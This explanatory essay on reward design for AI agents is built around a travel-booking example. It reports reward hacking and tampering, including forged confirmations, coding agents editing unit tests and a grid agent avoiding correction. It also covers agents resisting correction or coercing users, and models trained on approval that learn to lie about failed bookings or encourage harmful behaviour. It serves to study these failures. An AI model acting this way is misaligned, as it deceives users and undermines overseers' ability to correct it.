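Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model the state of the world, s, as L numbers, one for each feature that a person values. The person's utility U rises with every feature. A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits how much of everything the world can contain at once, and each feature has a lowest possible value. The agent maximises a proxy that rises with J of the features, where J is less than L, and ignores the rest. They prove that if the agent's optimisation converges to a state, every ignored feature is at its minimum in that state.

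The proof is short. Suppose the process has settled and some ignored feature is still above its minimum. The agent could reduce that feature slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature in the proxy. This would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth) gives an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), though x could equally be the quality of a traveller's flight and y the quality of the rest of the trip. True value is x + y, but the agent's reward is x alone. Both features draw on one budget, 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each further unit of either uses twice as much of it as the one before. Neither feature can fall below 0.

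| Stage | Flight (x) | Rest of trip (y) | Budget used | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| The agent spends what is left on the flight | 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| It moves money from the trip to the flight | 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| It can move no more | 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

In the best affordable trip, x and y are both about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. The agent comes close to that early on, so a developer looking at the results then would have been pleased with the reward.

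Whether the theorem applies to the cancelled room depends on whether the refund can increase the agent's reward. If the reward is a yes-or-no check on the flight, the agent gains nothing by cancelling and is indifferent to the room. If the reward also rose with the quality of the seat, and the hotel refund could pay for a better one, the agent would have a reason to cancel. The same would be true of the airport car and the dinner.

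Driving a feature to its minimum isn't necessarily disastrous, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask when optimisation must end badly. Their condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or undesirable. They prove that, under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level, provided an ignored feature can fall far enough.

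Neth finds the condition too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because the lower limit on a feature may keep the person from ending up worse off. If the trip starts at x = 2 and y = 2, with a true value of 4, the agent's final state is worth 4.25, a small gain. The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower bound, and surely a proxy can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a replacement called Actual Balance, which requires that some ignored feature is above its minimum today and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. The trip that starts at 3 and 3 meets this condition, but the one that starts at 2 and 2 doesn't. Actual Balance would be easier to check in practice, since a designer can ask of each omitted feature whether losing it entirely would outweigh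 anything the agent could gain. The result still concerns the long run, and none of these theorems shows how soon the decline begins.

Listing every feature would not be enough either. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a post about research at Dovetail Research, gives the example of a restaurant agent that values the same two things as its owners, the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but weighs them differently. Depending on the weights, the agent's preferred outcome can lie anywhere on the frontier of what the budget allows, including serving as many meals as possible and satisfying nobody. The accompanying paper, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), measures such damage by a ceiling on how much people value the result in the limit of optimisation. These results show that harmful reward functions can pass a given test of similarity to human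 values but, as the post acknowledges, not how often training would produce one.

Marklund and colleagues derive a lower bound on the information a designer would have to supply. The bound is the product of two factors. The first grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. The second is roughly the number of alternative outcomes the designer must also specify, because the agent may be unable to bring about the preferred one. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

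The bound assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is far from true of a language model, which can presumably infer from one cancelled hotel room that people dislike losing other rooms. Marklund and colleagues also consider an agent that generalises perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes and not at all between them. In that case, the second factor stays large if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. The argument therefore depends on how far real models generalise about what people value, which the proof doesn't settle.

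### Remedies for an incomplete reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies and a combination of them. One is to have the agent hold every ignored feature constant. It then can't trade any of them away, so any gain on the proxy is a gain in utility. In the trip example, the agent would stop at x = 3.58 with y still at 3. They admit it is hard to make an agent preserve a large and unknown set of features.

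The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. A feature's sensitivity is the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources used. At x = 4 and y = 2, a small improvement in flight quality, x, takes four times the resources of the same improvement to the rest of the trip, y. So y is four times as sensitive, and the designer should now reward it. If the agent wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the updates, rewarding the most sensitive features guarantees improvement until the highest sensitivities are equal. The designer can do better still by combining the remedies, repeatedly rewarding the most and least sensitive features while the agent holds the others fixed. Under some further conditions on the shapes of U and C, this process converges to the best feasible state.

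Neth replies that a designer who could measure every feature and its sensitivity would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a less demanding approach, which is to optimise the best available proxy, stop when things seem to be getting worse, and try to build a better proxy. This requires somebody to notice the decline and an agent that lets people stop it.

Limiting the agent also helps. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a reward with very little information about what the designer wants can improve on the starting point, if the optimisation is gentle enough and the available starting policies differ in value. The RLHF term that keeps a chat model near its starting point is one such limit. But a constrained agent finds fewer of the strategies that made outcome-based reward attractive.

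### Scores computed from reports

So far r has taken the world state as its input, but no program has access to it. Programs work from booking records, sensor readings or survey answers, which an agent may be able to change.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. An agent tampers with the function if it alters the program that computes the reward or corrupts the feedback that trains that program. One of their hypothetical agents receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and writes its own update that always gives the maximum reward. An agent tampers with the inputs if it changes the information that reaches the program but not the program itself. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear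 to be at its destination, and stops driving.

Suppose the travel agent's developer checks for the Saturday flight by searching the user's inbox for a confirmation from the airline. An agent that can write to the inbox could forge the email, which would be input tampering. If it could reach the developer's server, it could edit the check to always return 1. The overreaching agent does neither, and the check correctly reports that its flight is on Saturday.

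Everitt and colleagues analyse these incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which a square stands for a decision, a circle for a fact about the world and a diamond for a reward. In a simplified version of one diagram, arrows run from a square for the agent's first action to two circles, one for the next world state and one for the reward function in force at the next step. An arrow runs from each circle to a diamond for the next reward. The designer wants the agent to earn that reward by changing the world state, but the diagram shows that the agent could also earn it by changing the reward function.

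An agent can have a reward-based reason to influence something only if that thing lies on such a route, so removing the route removes the reason. A route can exist without giving the agent a reason, however. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward everywhere would gain nothing by changing that function.

They illustrate this with a small grid in which the agent should carry diamonds to a goal area. By mistake, its reward function pays for rocks instead. The function gets corrected if the agent walks past the user, and certain tiles switch the payment for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward-maximiser sets both payments to +1 and collects everything. The paper describes several designs without that incentive:

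| Design | What the agent maximises | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Current reward function | Future states, scored by the function in force now | It may leave itself unable to pursue a corrected goal |
| Direct learning | The intended reward, with the user's feedback as evidence about it | The designer must specify how feedback relates to intentions |
| Counterfactual reward | The function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | It may ignore a correction that would not have occurred under that policy |
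| Belief-based reward | A score computed from the agent's own estimate of the world state | The reward function must interpret that estimate correctly |

The belief-based design deals with inputs, while the other designs deal with the reward function, so a designer can combine them. Feedback-based designs leave the agent with a reason to seek more information about what the user wants. This is usually welcome, though Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user.

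The current-function design also requires deciding whether the agent should plan for changes to its reward function. If the agent takes into account that a corrected function would change its later actions, it has a reason to protect the present function, and on the grid it avoids the user. If it plans as though the present function will always guide it, it neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles. This second result requires a reward function that scores only states and influences the world only through the agent's actions.

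These results concern agents that plan to maximise a stated objective. A chat model trained on scores doesn't need such a plan. If it tries forging an email and its score goes up, training reinforces the forgery. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. That has changed. Marklund and colleagues point to recent reports of coding agents that modified unit tests to improve their benchmark results. They also imagine an agent that runs software for an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which exploits a poor measure of safety. It then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes, which is tampering.

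For the travel agent, the developer can query the airline directly, using credentials the agent doesn't have. Everitt and colleagues don't expect this kind of isolation to keep working against increasingly capable agents, but it would stop a forged email today.

### Small effects and long delays

A missed flight is easy to trace to a false message, but many effects of conversation are smaller, come later, and are hard to separate from everything else that happens to the user. Suppose a developer suspects that one style of advice raises people's scores on a well-being questionnaire by 0.02 standard deviations after three months. If the standard deviation is 20 points, that is an increase of 0.4 points. An effect of this size may still matter across a hundred million users.

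To find out, the developer assigns users at random to the two styles. The usual formula for the number of users in each arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists. With d = 0.02, n is 2 × 7.84 / 0.0004, or about 39,000 users in each arm. Detecting an effect ten times as large would take about 390. If users' answers to a questionnaire before the experiment correlate at 0.7 with their answers to the later one, adjusting for the earlier answers roughly halves the number needed, to 20,000 in each arm.

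That experiment answers one question about two styles, three months later. Training has to determine which way to update the model from much smaller batches. In a batch of 1,000 conversations, half in each style, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/500), or about 0.063 standard deviations, which is three times the effect. The worse style would come out ahead in about 38% of such batches, and the update would push the model the wrong way. If one user from each arm is compared, the user with the better advice has the higher score only 50.6% of the time.

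Averaging over enough batches removes random errors but not biases. If contented users are a little more likely to answer the questionnaire, and one style affects who answers, the resulting bias could easily exceed 0.02 standard deviations, and more data would make the model learn it more reliably. A longer horizon makes all this worse because unrelated events have more time to add noise. If the noise doubles the variance, it also doubles the number of users needed.

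A developer can avoid waiting for a later outcome by training a model to predict it and using the prediction as the reward. This signal is immediate and less noisy, but it is again a proxy, and its errors would have to be smaller than the effect being measured. World-state reward is most reliable when effects are large, quick and recorded, as with bookings and files.

### Paying an agent for the later world

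Boxed Myopic AI was designed to have no reason to shape the world outside its room. Designers who reward an agent for the state of the world deliberately give it such a reason, including a reason to influence people. A travel agent rewarded for trips without missed flights could achieve a perfect record by talking nervous users out of travelling.

Silver and Sutton (2025) make the most ambitious case for such rewards in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that human judgement limits what an agent can learn, because raters who judge advice before anyone has followed it can't reward a better strategy unless they recognise it as better. They would replace this "prejudgement" with grounded rewards, which are based on the consequences of the agent's actions. A health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's could be the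 student's exam results. People can also supply grounded signals, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good instead of judging the recipe.

Silver and Sutton propose that a neural network choose and weigh the reward signals according to the user's goal, instead of having the agent maximise one fixed signal. The user's feedback would adjust the network over time to increase their satisfaction, while the agent optimises the signals the network selects. A small amount of human data could therefore direct a great deal of learning. They see a safety benefit in this, because if an agent began turning everything into paperclips, people would show concern and its reward would change before it had gone far. Real trials also take time, which may slow down AI self-improvement. They concede that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act over long periods, and that nothing guarantees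 perfect alignment.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful future systems will probably learn this way but rejects the safety argument. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he considers the proposed reward signals one at a time. An agent rewarded for recorded steps could attach the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. An agent rewarded for a Spanish exam result in five years could acquire money and bribe or threaten the examiner. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent can coerce the user into giving good feedback. He argues that adjusting the weights on a hundred such signals doesn't help if every possible combination rewards something dangerous.

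Byrnes disagrees with Silver and Sutton about whether correction will still work when it is needed. Developers now train an agent, see what it does wrong, and change the reward. Byrnes expects this loop to keep working and producing impressive products for some time, until an agent plans well enough to treat correction as another obstacle. It would then behave well until people could no longer stop it. Silver and Sutton's view requires the warning signs to appear and the correction to take effect before that point, and they give no argument that this will happen. The designs of Everitt and colleagues suggest part of an answer. An agent that plans as though its present reward will never change has no reason to resist correction, though it could still threaten the examiner.

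Byrnes shows that each signal has a dangerous maximum, but this matters most for an agent able to find it, and he leaves open the possibility that a better reward function exists. He also exempts the language models of 2025 because he thinks they take most of their behaviour from human text. That exemption is weaker now, because he attributed small but growing amounts of callous behaviour in these models to the growing role of reinforcement learning, and the current training recipes described earlier use a great deal of reinforcement learning.

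Both sides accept that the time horizon matters. Byrnes grants that rewarding fitness over the next hour might remove the motive for large schemes, but it would also sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. A travel assistant can do without that planning. Its developer could count reward until the traveller is home, which would leave the assistant little to gain from amassing money or influence for later years. That period includes the colleague's Friday night, though someone would still have to include the room in the check.

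## Scoring effects that pass through the user

Developers can't use final-state checks to determine whether a user was wise to believe an assistant or follow its advice. Chat products often ask the user through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but people can press these before they have acted on the answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

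In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as a combination of several changes, including ones to memory and data freshness and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable replies.

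As a made-up example, suppose the primary signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up a tenth of the total, the candid reply scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.63. Once the thumbs signal's share passes a third, the flattering reply scores higher. Several small changes that favor the flattering reply can therefore each pass when tested separately but fail when combined.

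OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the small group of users who tried it had liked it. That trial's measures included thumbs-up clicks, so it shared a bias with the reward it was meant to check. Neither account reports an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal, so how much it contributed to the problem is unknown.

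### What training on approval teaches a model

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a model on user approval. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models.

In one set of conversations, the user wanted to book something, such as a flight, and the assistant's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a poor rating if the assistant mentioned the error. The model learned to avoid this by claiming that the booking had succeeded (as in the flight example), trying to talk the user out of the trip (for example, by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in that weather), or continuing to ask for details as if nothing had gone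 wrong.

In another set, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of these users susceptible, meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. The model learned to encourage those users and to give the others appropriate advice.

Even a small group of susceptible users can affect what a model learns, because a policy chooses its reply according to the conversation. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and encouragement earns a reward of 0.9 from them and 0.1 from everyone else, while sound advice earns 0.4 and 0.8. If the model had to treat everyone alike, it would give sound advice and average 0.792. If it can tell the groups apart, it can encourage the susceptible users, give everyone else sound advice, and average 0.802. A developer watching the average would hardly notice the difference,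 but in the susceptible users' conversations encouragement earns more than double the reward for sound advice, so training pushes the model towards encouragement there.

The remedies they tried worked only partly. In the therapy conversations, harm fell very little even when safety examples made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The researchers deliberately built situations in which approval and benefit diverge, so the experiments show what happens when a model is trained on such ratings, but not how often real users give them.

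Data from real users suggests that some rate potentially harmful conversations favourably. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that they could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. The study measured potential rather than actual harm, since transcripts rarely show what users did afterwards.

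Approval can't be the whole cause of sycophancy, because models are sycophantic before anyone trains them on preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of training. After the stage in which a model learns to imitate example replies, its sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. None of this training used thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from live users, so the result doesn't rule out that the signal OpenAI added contributed to sycophancy, but it suggests that removing such a signal would leave much of the sycophancy in place.

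The effect of preference data also depends on who gives the preferences and what they are judging. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) measured how often people chose the more agreeable of two replies, minus how often they chose the less agreeable one. The margin was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries to capture diverse values. When a user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the margin rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Averaging over all topics would hide these cases, where agreement does the most harm.

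*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a theory that fits this mixed picture. Under this theory, preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are over-represented among the starting model's high-reward replies. A developer could test for this before training by sampling many replies to the same prompt, scoring them, and checking whether the highest-scoring replies flatter the user more than the rest.

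### What happens to people who take the advice

Users' approval of a conversation may not predict whether it benefits them later. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested the effects of a single conversation (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). It randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to nine groups. Eight groups spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, under prompts that differed in safety guidance, how actionable the advice was, and whether the model had personal information about the participant. The ninth group talked about hobbies.

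Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions. More than 60% followed even high-stakes advice. Immediately after the chat, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower on well-being than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 on a combined scale, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. The advice changed what people reported doing without detectably improving their well-being. Since every participant talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

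A newer trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, varied sycophancy itself and followed 1,364 people in the United States for three weeks. Participants who used an AI discussed personal topics with it every other day, and it either affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. People with the sycophantic AI felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people with the neutral one. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though the time they spent with other people didn't change. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

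If a developer rewarded this system for how users felt at the end of each session, training would favour the version that left them less satisfied with their social lives. Rewarding it for whether they came back would probably have the same result. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a social chat product whose developers tested new versions by measuring engagement over a week, which is longer than one conversation, but engagement is still a form of approval. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic AI higher for quality and trust and said they were more likely to return to it, although it had made them less willing to repair a conflict with another person.

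A later questionnaire about the user's life is a better measure, but it needs a comparison group. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. Changes in how competent, useful and close the AI seemed came mainly from repeated use, and less from whether it had personal information about the user. A developer who looked only at the trend could easily mistake the effect of familiarity for the effect of a new reward.

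### Hindsight feedback

Rewarding a model with such questionnaires would mean waiting weeks for each score, and the scores would have the sample-size problem described in "Counting reward over the state of the world". *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", instead proposes simulating the consequences and showing them to the rater before asking for a rating.

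They begin with what the user actually gets. Suppose the consequences play out over the N steps after the conversation ends. The user's utility, U, is the discounted sum of r(s, a; θ) over that time, where s is the state of the world, a is what the user does, and θ stands for the user's preferences. Let z be the state of mind in which the conversation leaves the user, and EU(s, z) the utility they can expect if the world is really in state s and they act on z. There are then two ways to value the conversation:

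- Foresight value: the average of EU(s, z) over the states s that the user now believes possible
- Hindsight value: the average of EU(s, z) over states s drawn from a world model that has not seen the reply

In the foresight value, z determines both what the user does and how well the user expects things to turn out, so an assistant can raise the score by making the user more optimistic. In the hindsight value, z affects only what the user does. The facts used to judge the outcome don't depend on z, so a false reply can lead the user to a different choice but can't make that choice turn out better.

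Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television and none of the three on offer is 8K. Buying one that meets the need is worth 1, buying one that doesn't is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the assistant falsely says that the first television is 8K and the shopper becomes 90% sure of it, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a value of 0, so the lie gets a higher rating if ratings are based on expectations. The hindsight value of the lie is −1, because the television isn't 8K.

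### The shopping experiments

Liang and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated shop with ten product categories. In each conversation, the assistant had a table of three options, each with a price and eight features, such as resolution or screen size. A feature could be present, absent or unspecified. The shopper couldn't see the features and had to ask about them. The scoring rule was:

- No purchase: 0
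- A purchase that doesn't meet the shopper's requirement: −1
- A purchase that does: the lowest price among suitable options, divided by the price paid

If two televisions meet the requirement and cost $1,000 and $1,500, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.67. This rule only measured results. The training signal came from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, which played the shopper, simulated the outcome and judged which of two conversations was better. Each type of task had 10,000 comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,200 test cases.

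When the simulated shopper gave its judgement straight after the chat, a trained Llama-2-7B model achieved an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its true utility was −0.71, far worse than if shoppers had bought nothing. It had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't. When the shopper found out whether the purchase met the requirement before judging, training produced a satisfaction of 0.41 and a true utility of 0.18, which is only a little better than buying nothing.

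They then recruited 200 people online and had them shop for products that met given requirements, using one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product was suitable, and everyone rated the assistant again.

| Measure | Model trained on immediate judgements | Model trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
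| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have no reason to prefer the hindsight model. Participants rated the two models differently only after learning what they had bought. The study is good evidence that the lies learned from simulated shoppers also fool real ones. It is weaker evidence about real purchases, because participants shopped to meet assigned requirements and read about the outcome instead of experiencing it.

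### What a simulated outcome can miss

Liang and colleagues argue that the world model's errors do limited damage because they don't depend on what the assistant says. In the television example, suppose the world model wrongly assigns a 20% chance to the first set having 8K. The lie scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1), or −0.6, which is worse than the honest answer's 0. The lie would outscore the honest answer only if that probability exceeded 50%. When Liang and colleagues used the assistant's own, smaller model to simulate outcomes, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12 but stayed positive.

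Independence stops an assistant from creating errors in the simulator, but training can still exploit existing ones. If hotels always refund cancellations in the simulator, an assistant that recommends cancelling will score well every time. *CharacterFlywheel* reports a similar failure with an ordinary reward model. On real users' messages, the reward model preferred the new replies from one version of the product 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate, yet a measure of how much people used the product fell by 2.9%.

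The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the difference in value between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, cutting off the simulation can cause an error of up to about 1.09 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. These limits assume that everything before the cutoff is simulated accurately. If the simulation covered only the hour after the conversation with the false travel agent, it would show a contented user, because the missed flight is still days away.

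The rater may also lack information about choices the user didn't make. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't find out that a suitable product had been available. An assistant could therefore escape a bad rating by talking people out of good choices. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant similarly learned to steer users away from a trip it had failed to book. To catch this, the rater would need to see what would have happened if the user had gone ahead.

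Finally, U is the user's utility, so even a perfect simulation of the user's future would leave out harm to anyone else unless the user learns of it and minds it. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies should offer a mode optimised for long-term well-being, and they recommend adding constraints for harm to others because a user's satisfaction doesn't capture it. The study in which sycophantic advice made people less willing to repair a conflict illustrates the need, since the other person in the conflict never rates the chat.

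Developers could also collect hindsight ratings from real users. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that asks users to rate a chat, monitors their browsing for a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel plans, and then asks again. In a two-week trial with eight people, it captured 182 conversations and obtained 71 follow-ups. Most changes in trust were decreases, which participants attributed to checking the answer or looking at their options again. The trial was too small to establish how common such decreases are, but it shows that asking again later is practical, at least for users who agree to have their browsing monitored.

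### The flight example a week later

Suppose the travel agent's developer asks the user for a rating a week after the chat. By then the user has either flown on Saturday or failed to, and has heard from the colleague.

| Behaviour | Rating in the chat | Rating a week later | Later rating against the average of all four (0.375) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.525 |
| Overreaching | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.075 |
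| Passive | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.075 |
| False | 0.85 | 0 | −0.375 |

The user's slight annoyance at having to answer a question has faded, and the careful agent is now the only one rated above average. Training on these ratings would make the careful agent more common and the other three rarer, starting with the false agent.

However, the overreaching agent gets a low score only if the colleague phones the user. The colleague might instead find another hotel, pay for it and say nothing to avoid embarrassing a friend. The user would then rate the overreaching agent at 0.9, the same as the careful one, even though the colleague had lost the room. Training would no longer favour either agent, just as with the goal-only check on the airline's records.

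### Preferences the agent can change

Hindsight feedback treats the user's preferences, θ, as fixed, but conversation can change them. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, participants with the sycophantic AI felt almost as well understood by it after three weeks as by the people in their lives. They were also less satisfied with those people, and the narrower gap in feeling understood statistically accounted for part of this lower satisfaction. Someone who rates an assistant after such a change may be judging it by a standard that the assistant helped to set.

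Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem by letting the preferences that define a good outcome change along with the state of the world, partly because of the AI's actions. The designer then has to decide which of these preferences to use when judging outcomes.

Suppose a user likes cheap, simple trips. An assistant could book one, or it could spend several months getting the user interested in airline status and lounges and then book an expensive trip. Before those months, the user would rate the cheap trip 0.7 and the expensive one 0.2. Afterward, the user would rate the expensive trip 0.9.

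If the reward uses the preferences held afterwards, persuasion earns 0.9 and leaving the user alone earns 0.7, so the assistant has an incentive to make users easier to please. Using the preferences held beforehand removes that incentive, because persuasion then earns only 0.2. But it also counts every change of taste as a loss, including welcome ones. An assistant scored this way would keep booking trains for a nervous traveller who wants help learning to enjoy flying. Scoring each moment by the preferences held at that moment doesn't solve the problem either, because the assistant can still increase its reward by creating tastes early that are easy to satisfy later.

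Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows influence the person wouldn't want or is too cautious to be much use. Under one of the cautious objectives, an outcome is acceptable only if every version of the person would prefer it to what would have happened without the AI's influence. In the example, this would rule out the lounges, since the original user objects. It could also rule out the help with flying if the present, nervous self places no value on becoming a frequent flyer. There may be no neutral formula, but a designer can at least ask people early on which changes they would welcome, though that lets their earlier preferences decide.

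### Taking the user's mind out of the reward

A different approach is to stop paying the agent for changing the user's mind at all. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from a causal diagram of how an action leads to reward. For a conversational agent, a simple version has four parts: the agent's action A, the user's state of mind B, the outside world W and the rating R. The arrows are:

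- A → W: a tool call moves the flight
- A → B: a message changes what the user believes or likes
- B → W: the user acts on that belief or taste
- W → R and B → R: the rating depends on what happened and on what the user thinks of it

The designer marks B as off limits and rewards the agent only for effects that don't pass through it. To do this, the designer chooses a neutral action a₀, such as replying "I'm looking into it", and works out the state of mind it would have produced. The score for a real action a is then

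E[ R(W(a, B(a₀)), B(a₀)) ]

The score is calculated with the world responding to what the agent actually did, but with the user's mind (B) as the neutral action would have left it. The agent therefore cannot raise the score by influencing B.

Suppose the rating is the sum of two terms, 0.4 if the flight has moved and 0.5 if the user believes it has. Suppose also that after the neutral reply, the user does not believe the flight has moved.

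| Action | Ordinary rating | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the flight and says so | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Moves the flight and says nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Says it has moved the flight but does nothing | 0.5 | 0 |

The lie now scores 0, but the table shows that telling the user about the change also scores 0. So does warning the user that their passport will expire before the trip, because a warning can help only by changing what the user believes and does. Most of what a conversational agent does for people works this way, so an assistant trained only on a path-specific score would have no reason to explain, teach or warn.

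The method is also difficult to apply, because the designer needs a causal model accurate enough to estimate what the user would have thought after a different reply, and the choice of neutral action affects the scores. As with Boxed Myopic AI, an agent with no incentive to mislead users may still do so by accident, so the method suits things that are hard to disturb without trying. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt present it as a way to remove the incentive to manipulate. A designer who also wants users to be well informed needs additional measures, such as the penalties for leaving people misinformed in "Penalising side effects that nobody listed".

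On the same diagram, hindsight feedback removes fewer paths. It aims to stop a false belief from raising the rating directly but keeps the path through the user's actions, so the passport warning earns credit when the user renews the passport in time. That makes it the better choice for beliefs about facts, which can be checked against later events. Tastes can't be checked this way, because no later event can show that a user was wrong to start liking airport lounges. A designer could combine the two methods by rating the trip once the facts are known, using the tastes the user would have had without the assistant's persuasion. Someone would still have to estimate those tastes and make an exception for users who had asked for help changing them.

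## Scoring effects that pass through tools

If the colleague never mentions the lost room, even a rating given a week after the chat won't reflect the loss. But the hotel's booking system recorded the cancellation as soon as the agent made it. When an agent acts through tools, a program can compute a reward from such records without asking for anyone's opinion.

### From a snapshot to a score

A developer can build this kind of reward in four steps:

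1. Save a snapshot of the starting state, including every booking, file and balance that the tools can change.
2. Let the agent work in a test copy of those systems, usually with a simulated user, and log every tool call.
3. Read the state again when the agent has finished.
4. Compare the end state with the snapshot and with what the task required, and turn the result into a number.

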